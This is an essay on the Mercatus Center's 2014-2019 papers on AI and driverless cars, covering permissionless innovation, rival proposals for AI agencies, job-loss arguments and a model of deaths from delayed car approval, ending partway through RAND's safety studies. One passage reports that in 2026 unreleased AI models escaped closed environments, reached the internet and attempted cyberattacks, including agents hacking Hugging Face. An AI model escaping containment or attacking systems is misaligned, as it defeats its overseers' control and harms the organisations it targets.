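# The Mercatus Center's policy papers on AI and driverless cars, 2014 to 2019

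## The Mercatus Center, its authors and the papers

Between 2014 and 2019, researchers at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, published a series of papers and government filings on artificial intelligence and driverless cars. They argued that governments should let companies develop and sell these technologies without asking permission first, and should deal with harms after they appear, mainly through courts and existing law. They called this approach "permissionless innovation" and contrasted it with the precautionary principle, under which a developer must prove a product harmless before anyone may use it. Adam Thierer, a senior research fellow at the centre, wrote or co-wrote nearly all of the texts. Several responded to federal offices that had asked the public how to treat the new technology.

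### The centre and its funding

The Mercatus Center takes its name from the Latin word for market and says it studies how markets solve problems. It dates its founding to 1980 and says it uses the methods of economists including Friedrich Hayek, Elinor Ostrom and James Buchanan. The university's provost appoints its faculty director, the economist Tyler Cowen, but the centre is a separate non-profit and receives no money from the university or any government. Around 2019 it said that 58% of its support came from foundations, 40% from individuals and 2% from businesses. It also said that its scholars choose their own projects and do no research for hire.

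Tax filings give an outside check on part of this. According to ProPublica's digest of the filings, *Mercatus Center Inc*, the centre's revenue rose from $20.7 million in the fiscal year that ended in August 2014 to $30.8 million in fiscal 2019, and contributions made up 98 to 99% of it every year. The digest does not break down contributions by donor, but it lists the industrialist Charles Koch, a major financier of free-market organisations, as an unpaid board member in all six years.

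Evidence on individual donors comes from the donors' own disclosures, often as reported by the centre's critics. SourceWatch, a wiki critical of corporate influence on politics, lists $8.8 million from the Charles G. Koch Foundation between 2002 and 2012 in its entry *Mercatus Center*. That averages about $0.8 million a year, against total revenue of $13.8 million in fiscal 2012, so the foundation was an important donor but far from the only one. The entry also lists $5.5 million between 2010 and 2012 from DonorsTrust and Donors Capital Fund, which it describes as linked to Koch. It quotes Clayton Coppin, a historian who had taught at George Mason, calling the centre "a lobbying group disguised as a disinterested academic program". Coppin wrote this in a confidential study for Bill Koch, Charles's brother, who fought him in court for years.

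In 2018 the university released some of its gift agreements with the Koch Foundation after a former student requested them under freedom of information law. According to CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university*, the agreements paid for professorships at Mercatus and gave the foundation two of the five seats on the committees that chose the professors. The foundation had similar rights on advisory boards that could recommend firing a professor. The university's president, Angel Cabrera, had denied for years that the gifts limited academic independence. He now wrote that the agreements fell short of the standards he expected, but insisted that donors had never controlled academic decisions. The foundation called the agreements old and inactive. Faculty members then pressed for disclosure and for two seats on a committee that would review gifts, according to The Christian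 Science Monitor's *George Mason faculty wants disclosure of Koch agreements*. The dispute concerned professorships, but most people who wrote the AI and car papers were research fellows or student fellows.

Technology companies gave money too. *Working the Refs*, a database that the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project published in August 2021, lists Mercatus among 58 organisations that Google, Facebook and Amazon had all reported funding at some point since 2015. The group's 2019 report, *Google and the Koch Network*, lists the centre among at least 32 non-profit groups and universities that had received money from both Google and the Koch network since 2010. Google was testing driverless cars, so it had a direct stake in one of the papers' subjects. But if businesses supplied only about 2% of the centre's income, the sums were probably small compared with those from foundations and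 individuals.

### The authors and the papers in order

The series began with Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation*, which appeared in 2014, with a second edition in 2016, and set out a general rule for new technology. He and his colleagues then applied the rule in turn to drones, wearable devices, cryptocurrency, 3D printing, the sharing economy and medical devices. In March 2016 Thierer and Michael Wilt condensed it into a ten-point checklist for policymakers. The authors therefore already had a position when they came to AI, drawn mostly from the history of the internet.

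*Removing Roadblocks to Intelligent Vehicles and Driverless Cars* (Thierer and Hagemann 2014) was the first of the papers. It appeared as a working paper in September 2014, and the *Wake Forest Journal of Law & Policy* published a law review version in 2015. Ryan Hagemann then held a Bastiat Fellowship, which Mercatus gives to graduate students. Driverless cars were still being tested. Google's had covered about 700,000 miles without a crash by April 2014, but they needed a person ready to take over. That put them at level 3 on the scale then used by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets vehicle safety standards. The scale ran from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 4, where the occupant supplies only a destination. Nevada had a licensing scheme, while California, Florida and Michigan allowed testing, though Michigan required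 a driver on board. Over a dozen other states were studying the question or drafting licence requirements. Thierer and Hagemann wanted lawmakers to hold back while the technology matured and the courts worked out who should pay for accidents.

The series first covered AI two years later, because the White House asked about it. In May 2016 the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science office, announced four public workshops on AI, and in June it invited written comments from the public. On 22 July, the closing day, Thierer and Castillo (2016) filed *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a five-page reply urging "prudence, patience" and light-touch regulation. Andrea Castillo, later Castillo O'Sullivan, was a programme manager at the centre. Hagemann sent the office a separate comment.

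In September 2016, NHTSA published a Federal Automated Vehicles Policy and asked for comments. The policy included the idea of premarket approval, under which a regulator would have to approve each driverless model before its maker could sell it. In *Comment on the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, filed on 22 November, Thierer and Watney (2016) opposed the idea and estimated how many deaths a delay would cause. Caleb Watney was a master's student on a Mercatus fellowship.

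The longest text on AI followed in August 2017, seven months after the administration that had asked for comments left office. Thierer (2017) announced the 54-page paper, written with Castillo O'Sullivan and Raymond Russell, in a blog post titled *New Mercatus Paper on “Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy”*. The paper grew out of the White House comment and repeats several passages almost word for word, including the definitions of both key terms. The added pages cover the economic promise of AI, the fear of job losses and the state of the technology.

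In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017) distinguished "weak" AI, built for one narrow task, from artificial general intelligence, which could become proficient in many fields. All AI then in use was weak, including spam filters, navigation systems, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Apple's assistant Siri. A stock-trading program, for example, could not find a route through rush-hour traffic. The authors expected most AI to stay this specialised for "the next few decades" and thought general intelligence was by no means inevitable. The first expectation held for about six years, until general-purpose language models came into wide use. The AI that the authors wanted to leave alone was mostly software whose mistakes stayed inside one application.

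The last texts turned from what governments should avoid to what they might do. In 2019 Hagemann, Jennifer Huddleston Skees and Thierer published "Soft Law for Hard Problems", an article in the *Colorado Technology Law Journal* on guidance, standards and other informal tools that steer companies without binding them. A short companion piece on driverless cars had appeared in *The Bridge*, a Mercatus outlet, in October 2018. In March 2019 NHTSA invited comments on General Motors' request to exempt a self-driving electric car from some of the agency's safety standards. Huddleston and Brent Skorup, both research fellows at the centre, replied on 20 May in favour of a permissive approach. Two days later they sent the reply to a House subcommittee that was examining road safety. In *Safety, Innovation, and Autonomous Vehicles*, Huddleston and Skorup (2019) also attached the 2016 filing, so Congress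 received its estimate of lives lost to delay two and a half years after NHTSA did.

According to notices on the papers, the opinions are the authors' own and do not represent official positions of Mercatus or the university. The consistency across the series comes mainly from Thierer and a small group of co-authors, most of whom have since left the centre. By November 2016, Hagemann was writing for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Thierer later joined the R Street Institute and Huddleston the Cato Institute, two other think tanks that favour limited government. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, which works on innovation policy.

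### Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

Both AI texts take their definition of permissionless innovation from Thierer's book: "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default". Exceptions are justified only by a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society, and any other problems can be dealt with when they arise. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to restrict a technology.

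The book's test doesn't say who decides whether a case is compelling, or whether a small chance of a very large harm would count. The authors also differed on when government should act. Thierer and Castillo allowed, near the end of their White House comment, that some AI technologies might warrant more attention from regulators if they "generate substantial risks to public welfare", which is easier to show than that serious harm will follow. Hagemann (2016), in *2017 Policy Priorities*, wanted government to step in once the prospect of harm became "realistic enough". A regulator could meet Hagemann's test with much weaker evidence than the book requires.

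Thierer and colleagues define the precautionary principle as the view that governments should restrict or forbid an innovation until its developers have shown that it will not cause any harm to individuals, groups, cultural norms, existing laws or traditions. Hardly any product could pass such a test, and other authors use the term for something much milder. The best-known version, in the Rio Declaration that governments adopted at the United Nations' 1992 environment conference, holds only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage.

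Under permissionless innovation, a company that has designed an electric scooter can start selling it immediately. If the brakes fail, injured riders sue and the company recalls the scooter. A city that wants to keep the scooter off the streets from the start has to make the case that it will do serious harm. Under the precautionary principle in the Mercatus sense, the company cannot sell the scooter until it has proved that the scooter will hurt nobody, a standard that bicycles could not meet either. Much ordinary product law lies between the two. A rule that every scooter must pass a brake test before sale restricts the seller in advance, but it requires evidence of reasonable safety, not proof of harmlessness. American car regulation worked roughly this way when the papers appeared. Manufacturers had to certify for themselves that their vehicles met federal standards, but they did not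 have to wait for a regulator's approval. A reader who accepts the authors' objections to the extreme version of the precautionary principle still has to judge these intermediate rules separately.

### Wildavsky and Postrel

In their notes, the authors cite earlier work behind the preference for acting late. Their main source on risk is Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist who argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer largely by trial and error. People try things, some go wrong, and the knowledge gained prevents worse accidents later. A society that forbids every trial whose safety is in doubt gives up that knowledge.

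Thierer and Castillo quote the part of his argument about regulators. A regulation has to be general, so it will forbid some actions that would have done good, including some that would have made people safer. Regulators also have to anticipate dangers, and because they often guess wrong about what is dangerous, they compensate with blanket prohibitions. The reasoning is strongest where errors are small, visible and easy to reverse, as with a faulty spam filter. It weakens as the first error becomes more harmful, because people can learn by trial and error only if they are able to try again.

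The authors take a broader picture of progress from the journalist Virginia Postrel. In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), she contrasted "dynamism", an open-ended process in which many people experiment and compete without a common plan, with "stasis", the wish to hold society still or steer it towards a chosen end. Thierer and Watney quote her while objecting to NHTSA's suggestion that it might regulate the software updates that carmakers send to vehicles already on the road. They argue that no code is perfectly safe and that engineers find and fix its weaknesses by running it in the world, so a regulator who freezes a design to keep it secure may leave cars less secure later. Postrel's dynamism supports the claim that systems improve through use, but it doesn't settle how much harm other road users should bear while a system improves. For cars, the authors tried to answer that question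 with numbers.

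## The case against special rules for AI

By 2017 several American legal scholars had proposed new federal bodies to deal with AI. Thierer and colleagues opposed the proposals as a group, in a single paragraph, although the proposals would have given government very different powers.

### The rival proposals

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) came closest to what the Mercatus authors feared. It proposed an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may go on sale. Before selling certain complex and dangerous algorithms, companies would have to show the agency that the product was safe and effective for its intended use, and that they had taken satisfactory measures against harmful misuse. Tutt thought that most algorithms, including most that learn from data, gave no cause for concern. He worried about learning systems in places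 such as cars and hospitals, because even their makers might be unable to predict or explain a failure. When IBM's Watson answered "Toronto" to a quiz question about US cities, its engineers could only guess why.

Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) proposed an AI Development Act that would influence companies through the courts. An agency would certify AI systems as safe, but companies could still sell systems without a certificate. Anyone harmed by a certified system would have to prove that a company had been negligent. If the system was uncertified, its makers and sellers would have to pay even if they had taken every care, and the victim could collect the full sum from any one of them. Companies that wanted a certificate would have to hand over their complete source code and test results. Scherer expressly withheld the power to ban products because he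 thought it would stifle innovation, but a small firm that could not insure itself against the stricter liability might feel that it had to apply for a certificate.

Calo (2014) made the most modest proposal. *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* called for a small body of engineers and lawyers to fund research and advise other agencies, lawmakers and courts. Ryan Calo's opening example was an investigation into Toyotas that accelerated without warning. NHTSA, the car safety agency, lacked the expertise to check the software and had to borrow engineers from NASA. Calo rejected a precautionary default for robots and called a full enforcement body "deeply inadvisable". But he wanted "the kernel of an agency" that could regulate robotics later, and noted that the Federal Radio Commission of the 1920s had grown into today's communications regulator, a history that opponents of regulation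 could take as a warning. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, acknowledged that Calo wanted no enforcement powers, but cited bureaucratic precedents as reasons not to rely on his good intentions.

Thierer and colleagues write that the proposed laws and agencies would set up a certification process "requiring innovators to subject their technologies to regulatory review". This roughly describes Tutt's proposal, though he meant only dangerous algorithms, but it is wrong for Scherer, whose process was voluntary. Their sentence ends with a phrase of Scherer's about ensuring "the safety and security" of AI, which in his article describes what the law would encourage companies to do if they skipped certification. They treat Calo more fairly by adding that some of the bodies might only give advice.

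Thierer and Castillo had been harsher in the White House comment of 2016, which called all these proposals precautionary, including Calo's. A year later they limited the charge to plans that gave regulators "broad prohibitory authorities", but did not mention that Scherer had designed his plan to avoid such authority. Dean Ball (2025), then a Mercatus research fellow, proposed a similar arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Private bodies would offer voluntary certification under government oversight, and developers who took part would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

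### The size of the benefits

The case against all such plans rests on four claims: AI will bring very large benefits; officials cannot foresee its harms, and it is too varied to regulate as one thing; past fears about technology have mostly proved wrong; and the internet flourished in the United States because the government held back from regulating it.

The main figure cited for AI's benefits is between $1.49 trillion and $2.95 trillion worldwide over ten years. The consultancy Analysis Group produced this estimate in a 2016 study for Facebook by extrapolating from broadband, mobile phones and industrial robots. Spread over the decade, it amounts to about 0.2% to 0.4% of world output at the time, which is a modest gain.

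Another figure is almost certainly a mistake. The authors write that yearly revenue from AI in healthcare would grow from $633.8 million in 2014 to more than $6.6 trillion in 2021. Revenue would have to nearly quadruple every year for seven years, and would end at more than a quarter of US gross domestic product. On the same page, they report a forecast of $3.1 trillion for the entire AI market in 2024, less than half the healthcare figure for 2021. If "trillion" is a misprint for "billion", growth comes to about 40% a year, in line with the other forecasts they cite.

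Even a correct total of the benefits would not show whether a particular rule is worth having. A law that required approval for surgical robots, for example, would not affect translation software. Judging that law would require knowing what share of the benefits it would delay and how much harm it would prevent. The Mercatus authors attempted that calculation only for driverless cars. They could answer that nobody can count the products that companies never build, and they argue that vague rules deter investment well beyond the products they target. That is a reason to write rules narrowly, and Tutt's proposal already limited approval to certain classes of algorithm.

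### Foresight, variety and the weak AI forecast

Officials who act early have to guess which harms will appear. Thierer and colleagues add that officials would struggle to define what they were regulating, since "AI" covers spam filters, fraud detection and medical diagnosis. A rule meant for experimental medicine might also apply to a harmless social media feature. Thierer's group cites Scherer, who had explained that people can develop AI without visible facilities, in many places at once and in forms that outsiders cannot inspect. Scherer also thought this made advance regulation hard, but he concluded that a specialist agency should define AI and revise the definition regularly.

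The usual objection to waiting is the dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The Mercatus argument addresses the first half of the dilemma but very little of the second. Its defenders can reply that early rules become entrenched too, and that a bad one may protect established companies for decades. Whether to wait therefore depends on which mistake would be easier to undo. Failing to regulate is probably the easier one to undo for a spam filter, but regulating may well be the easier one for a system that hospitals or power grids have come to rely on.

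Regulators can also make companies look for harms. In AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak cite the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, officials know little partly because there is a lack of regulation. But according to RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026), the FDA still treats AI largely as one more medical device. That approach suited software with a single fixed task but fits poorly with systems that developers retrain and that give many kinds of output. This supports the Mercatus complaint about rigid agencies, though the commentary recommends better oversight before and after sale, not less.

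Others accept that regulators lack technical knowledge and look for ways to supply it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, proposed that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. They argued that legislatures cannot easily turn public demands into technical rules and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable. Calo (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, doubted that law always lags behind technology, noting that the Federal Trade Commission enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive practices that applies to any product, old or new. He thought government lacked expertise, but he agreed with the Mercatus papers that general laws on AI might be unwise "at this early stage".

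The claim about variety depended on the authors' forecast that most AI would stay weak for decades, so policymakers could sort applications by risk and exempt the harmless ones. This view was common in 2017. Calo, who wanted more government involvement than the authors did, reported that nothing in AI research suggested a way to model the full intelligence of even a lower mammal.

The forecast proved wrong within a decade. The paper's example of weak AI was trading software that could not suggest three nearby Chinese restaurants. In 2026 a single general-purpose model can suggest the restaurants, write the trading software and explain a medical scan. Plenty of specialised software remains, but the most capable systems now fit the paper's description of artificial general intelligence.

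This makes their advice to sort applications harder to follow, because the same model may help with both homework and a cyberattack. It also gives regulators what they lacked in 2017, a single product from an identifiable company on which thousands of applications depend. Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly discuss regulating AI "as a technology", beyond its particular applications. Tutt's scheme has also become harder to apply, because an agency cannot easily decide whether a model is safe for its intended use when its maker intends it for almost any use.

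### Jobs and the record of past fears

Mass unemployment is the authors' main example of a prediction that keeps failing. Their examples include Aristotle, a fifteenth-century monk who attacked the printing press, and a 1963 LIFE magazine cover that called automation a "point of no return for everybody". They argue that each time, machines destroyed some occupations and people found work in new ones. Most Americans once worked on farms, and fewer than 3% do now, but the change did not leave the rest unemployed. The authors also cite a 2015 analysis by Colin Lewis, who found that companies making heavy use of industrial robots had added 1.25 million jobs in six years. That evidence is weaker because growing companies tend to both buy robots and hire people, and the count leaves out jobs lost at their competitors.

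The best-known estimate on the other side came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, who assessed 702 occupations in 2013 and put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation. Seamstresses and telemarketers had at least a 99% chance of being automated, while surgeons and social workers had less than 1%. Thierer and colleagues thought it "highly unlikely" that 47% of workers would leave their offices and never work again. But Frey and Osborne had estimated which jobs computers could technically take over, not how many people would end up unemployed, so Thierer and colleagues were answering a stronger claim than Frey and Osborne had made.

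One of the paper's footnotes gives a better reason for doubt. It quotes the economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth, who wrote that machines did not impoverish workers in the early nineteenth century because the machines "could only replace a limited number of human activities". If that is why workers were not impoverished, the past is a poor guide to machines that can do most kinds of office work. Calo reported in 2017 that many people expected AI to spread faster than earlier machines and to leave few sectors untouched, which would make retraining and temporary unemployment benefits less useful. The Mercatus authors advised workers to prepare for jobs that need creativity, nuanced communication or compassion. General-purpose models now write fiction and hold long, sympathetic conversations, so these jobs look less secure than they did, although that alone doesn't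 show that unemployment will rise.

The authors were more worried about wages than their history lesson suggests. They cite the economist David Autor, who found that Americans without a college education earned about 66% as much as graduates until the 1980s and only a little over 50% by the late 2000s. They also cite James Bessen, who warned that ordinary workers may wait decades to share in the gains from a major technology. In response they consider several kinds of help:

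- an "automation adjustment assistance" plan for displaced workers, adapted from the programme that compensates people who lose their jobs to foreign trade
- a universal basic income, which they trace to Milton Friedman's negative income tax
- a larger Earned Income Tax Credit, a wage subsidy that cost $67 billion in 2015

The Mercatus writers do not choose among these options, but they argue that automation makes society richer overall and that society should welcome it "as long as" those who lose receive appropriate compensation. They call automation a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, the economists' term for a change in which the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually do. Because the writers also want the compensation paid, their case for leaving the technology alone depends, where jobs are concerned, on Congress being willing to spend money.

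### The internet in the United States and Europe

Thierer and colleagues draw their positive evidence from the 1990s. The Clinton administration opened the internet to commerce in 1994. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. The following year, in a published framework, the White House told governments to avoid "undue restrictions on electronic commerce". The European Union adopted a Data Protection Directive in 1995 that limited how companies could collect and use personal data. Thierer and colleagues argue that the directive stunted the kind of advertising business that made Google and Facebook rich, and that European start-ups then struggled to raise money. They point to a 2015 list of the world's top 20 internet companies, which included eleven from the United States and none from the EU.

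Other differences between the two economies could produce the same result. In "The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation" (2024), Columbia law professor Anu Bradford attributes Europe's lag mainly to a fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract skilled immigrants. The Mercatus authors partly concede the point. They report a "growing consensus" that much of the gap is cultural, because Americans tolerate business failure better than Europeans do, but add that European policies also discourage risk-taking. Both explanations may be true, but a comparison of two continents cannot show how much each contributes. Light regulation of AI would also not by itself bring American attitudes or venture capital.

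The list also included nine companies in China, Japan and South Korea. China's internet firms grew under state licensing and heavy censorship, with many foreign rivals shut out, which is about as far from permissionless innovation as a large economy has gone. If protection from American competitors explains their success, as a defender of permissionless innovation could argue, then light regulation is only one of several ways to produce large internet companies.

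American policy also included special laws for new technology. Section 230, for example, removes liability that publishers would otherwise face. Calo observed in 2014 that Google had lobbied Nevada to regulate driverless cars, presumably because it wanted legal certainty. He also doubted that the hands-off approach could transfer to machines that act in the physical world, writing that "robots are software that can touch you." If a word processor crashes and destroys a document, the customer generally cannot sue the software company, but courts treat physical injuries such as a broken leg differently.

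### The exception for catastrophic harm

The 2017 paper repeats the White House comment's exception for AI that creates substantial risks to the public. It adds in footnote 212 that such technologies may deserve more attention from regulators when the threatened harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Read as a test, this wording requires all five properties at once, and the paper gives no example of a lesser harm that would qualify.

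Suppose experts see a 1% chance that a new AI system will cause an accident that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, more than most safety laws could prevent, but the risk fails the test because it is not highly probable. It also fails if experts cannot estimate the chance, since the burden of proof lies with whoever wants the restriction. The test also requires the harm to be immediate, but once a catastrophe is both likely and close, a regulator may have no time to write a rule.

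Thierer and colleagues set such a high bar for regulation because almost any invention can inspire a story about a small chance of disaster, and a regulator who acted on every such story would stop a great deal of useful work. But regulators can weigh the size of a possible loss along with its probability, and a modest risk that would not justify a ban can still justify a modest measure, such as testing or incident reports. Calo took roughly this position in 2017. He thought AI was very unlikely to threaten humanity and feared that the subject would distract policymakers from present harms, but he accepted that an unlikely risk deserved some attention if the possible loss was large.

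Events in 2026 show how much the test leaves out. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, unreleased models broke out of closed environments inside AI companies, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. In one case about 700 OpenAI agents hacked into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then called for slower development of the most advanced AI. It would have been hard to show in advance that such a break-in was highly probable, and the harm it did was tangible but neither irreversible nor catastrophic. Under the footnote, regulators would still have had no grounds to act, even with the companies' leaders asking for a slowdown.

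### Reception

Support came first from organisations that already shared the Mercatus authors' outlook. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, had argued in 2016 that policymakers should follow an "innovation principle" and assume that AI would be "fundamentally good". The authors quote him several times. They also had some support from specialists. A Stanford University panel of 17 experts warned in 2016 that regulation which stifled innovation or drove it abroad would be counterproductive, and the paper closes by agreeing.

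By June 2026 people had downloaded the paper by Thierer and colleagues 5,922 times from SSRN, an online library of academic papers. When American policymakers began to discuss licences for powerful AI systems, the R Street Institute, a think tank that Thierer had joined, restated the objections to Tutt in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*.

Other academic critics think even moderate regulation concedes too much to the technology. Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, objects that regulators who manage risks try to improve AI systems and rarely ask whether anyone should use them. Kaminski considers the current reliance on impact assessments too narrow and wants regulators to have more tools. R Street, by contrast, is worried about mandatory impact statements, among other proposals.

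## Driverless cars and the cost of delay

The Mercatus authors had a count of the deaths caused by the technology that driverless cars would replace, but no such count for AI in general. In 2012, 33,561 people died on American roads, about 92 a day, including 10,322 in crashes involving a drunk driver. Thierer and Hagemann argue that policymakers should compare driverless cars with this record rather than with perfection. They concede that a computer may not outperform an alert driver in every situation, but say it would still save lives on balance because it can't get drunk or fall asleep.

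The comparison holds for the country as a whole but less well for individual drivers. Drunk drivers account for about 31% of deaths and probably a small share of miles, so sober drivers are roughly 30% safer than average. A car that is 10% safer than average would put a sober driver at more risk than before. If careful people bought such cars first, deaths could rise for a while.

### The Eno estimates

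The forecast of lives saved comes from *Preparing a Nation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2013), which the engineers Daniel Fagnant and Kara Kockelman wrote for the Eno Center for Transportation, a Washington think tank. They estimated that driverless cars would save 1,100 lives a year if they made up 10% of the fleet, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%.

Fagnant and Kockelman's method is close to multiplication. They started from about 32,400 deaths a year and assumed that each driverless car would have 50% fewer crashes at the first level of adoption, 75% fewer at the second and 90% fewer at the third. Multiplying deaths by adoption and by crash reduction gives about 1,600, 12,100 and 26,200 lives saved. The published figures are lower mainly because they assumed that pedestrians and cyclists would get half of the benefit and motorcyclists a quarter. Lives saved rise twentyfold while adoption rises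 ninefold because they assumed that the cars would get safer as adoption grew.

The engineers based the 50% on the finding that over 40% of fatal crashes involve alcohol, drugs, distraction or fatigue, and the 90% on the belief that driver error is the main cause of more than 90% of crashes. Their estimates subtract crashes caused by human mistakes but add almost none for new mistakes by machines. They acknowledged that their analysis was "inherently imprecise". Thierer and Hagemann reprint the table of benefits without the rows of assumptions beneath it. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, estimated that cars which saw better than people and never became impaired would prevent only about a third of crashes, unless their designers also put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

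Like the Mercatus authors, the Eno Center warned against excessive caution in its report, but it differed on policy, recommending national guidelines for licensing driverless cars and federal standards on liability, security and privacy.

### Cars that must choose whom to hit

In 2014 the philosopher Patrick Lin raised an objection that better crash statistics would not settle. If a car cannot avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, and only one wears a helmet, software that minimises injuries would steer towards the rider with the helmet, punishing the one who took precautions. Lin argued that programmers who decide how bad each outcome is help determine who lives and dies, and that this calls for "care and transparency in reasoning".

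Thierer and Hagemann reply that Lin himself called these cases "very rare, if realistic at all", and that he left out the many people the technology would save. They leave the ethical questions to future research but insist that these must not delay experiments. Thierer and Watney add that engineers who spend their time on moral puzzles have less time to work on backup brakes, and that roadside sensors could prevent some of the dilemmas.

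This is a good reason not to make the whole industry agree on an answer before any company can sell a car. It does not answer Lin's request for transparency, because companies could publish their reasoning without delaying a launch. Some of these choices also come up many times a day, such as how a car passing a cyclist while a lorry approaches should divide a small risk between the cyclist and its own passengers.

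### Two kinds of error and the aircraft comparison

In their 2016 filing, Thierer and Watney borrow a distinction from antitrust law between a regulator wrongly blocking a good technology (a Type I error, or false positive) and wrongly allowing a bad one (a Type II error, or false negative). They consider the first worse because nobody knows what they have missed when a good product never appears, whereas people see the damage from a bad product on the market, and customers, courts and competitors correct it.

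The argument fits antitrust better than road safety. A company that overcharges may lose customers to a rival, but no later correction can help someone who has died in a crash. The claim that blocked technologies vanish also fits outright bans better than delays, since a car delayed by four years still reaches the market. The two errors can also be connected, because if one bad car frightens the public, politicians may block good ones as well.

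NHTSA had suggested premarket approval partly to speed up the "safe introduction and public acceptance" of driverless cars. Its model was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve each new aircraft design. Thierer and Watney point out that, by NHTSA's own account, FAA certification typically takes three to five years, and that the Boeing 787 took eight years and about 200,000 hours of FAA staff time. They think this alone is enough reason to reject premarket approval. This is a serious objection to copying the FAA's process, but a car regulator could choose a shorter one.

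Thierer and Watney's other evidence is that between 1985 and 2016 the US producer price index rose 167% for civilian aircraft and 43% for cars, or about 3.2% and 1.2% a year. They rule out the price of aluminium and economies of scale as causes of the gap, and conclude that FAA rules probably explain at least part of it.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of regulation. The index tracks the prices that manufacturers receive, so it includes their profits, and Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas in 1997 left two main producers of large airliners. Thierer and Watney infer economies of scale from the growth in miles flown, but those economies depend on how many aircraft a factory builds. The FAA was also certifying designs long before 1985. Its requirements can make aircraft expensive, but they cannot easily explain why prices keep rising faster unless they became stricter.

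The comparison also leaves out safety. According to the Eno report, the death rate per mile in aviation and rail is about 1% of the rate on the roads. Premarket approval explains only part of that difference, and it can fail. The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. But a comparison that counts the burdens of approval and not the deaths it may have prevented cannot show that approval does more harm than good.

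### The delay model

Thierer and Watney then estimated how many people would die if approval slowed the spread of driverless cars. Their model has four steps:

1. Total driving grows by 2% a year, and human drivers cause 1.106 deaths per 100 million miles.
2. Driverless cars go on sale in 2017 and replace human driving along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The curve levels off at 95% after 30 years.
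3. The cars are twice as safe as human drivers at the start and ten times as safe after 30 years. Each one covers 1.5 times as many miles as a car with a human driver.
4. Regulation stretches the curve. With a 10% slowdown, adoption moves at 90% of its original speed and takes 30 ÷ 0.9 years, or about 33. The model then compares deaths under the two curves.

The last column below divides the extra deaths by the years that each slowdown adds.

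| Slowdown | Length of changeover | Extra deaths | Extra deaths per added year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31 years | 15,500 | about 9,800 |
| 10% | 33 years | 34,600 | about 10,400 |
| 25% | 40 years | 112,400 | about 11,200 |
| 50% | 60 years | 378,500 | about 12,600 |

In the model, each year added to the changeover adds 10,000 deaths or somewhat more. The slowdowns it uses are illustrations, and Thierer and Watney say that nobody can predict how much approval would slow adoption. The model therefore estimates the deaths from a given delay without showing that approval would cause that delay.

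The result depends heavily on how safe the first cars are. Since each one drives 1.5 times as far, it has to be 1.5 times as safe per mile to keep total deaths level. A car twice as safe cuts deaths by a quarter, while one only as safe as a human driver raises them by half.

Thierer and Watney cite two sources for the starting figure: the journal version of the Eno report, by Fagnant and Kockelman (2015), and Tesla's record of one American death in 222 million miles on Autopilot. They admit that the Tesla sample is small. With only one death, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. Autopilot also needed a driver's supervision, so its record reflects the driver and the software together.

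The model also assumes that approval has no benefits. The cars are equally safe with or without it, so keeping a dangerous design off the road would save no lives, and approval has no effect on public trust. If approval reassured buyers enough to speed up adoption by 10%, the same calculation would show it saving roughly 25,000 lives. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) wrote that driverless cars would have to be at least as safe as people expect ordinary cars to be to win public trust, and that federal vehicle standards do not cover automated driving systems. A car with a steering wheel and pedals could therefore meet every federal standard even if its software drove badly.

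### RAND's two studies

The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, published two studies that bear on these assumptions. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they are as safe as people. If a car has a chance *F* of a fatal failure in any mile, the number of failure-free miles needed to reach a level of confidence *C* is

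*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*).

Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

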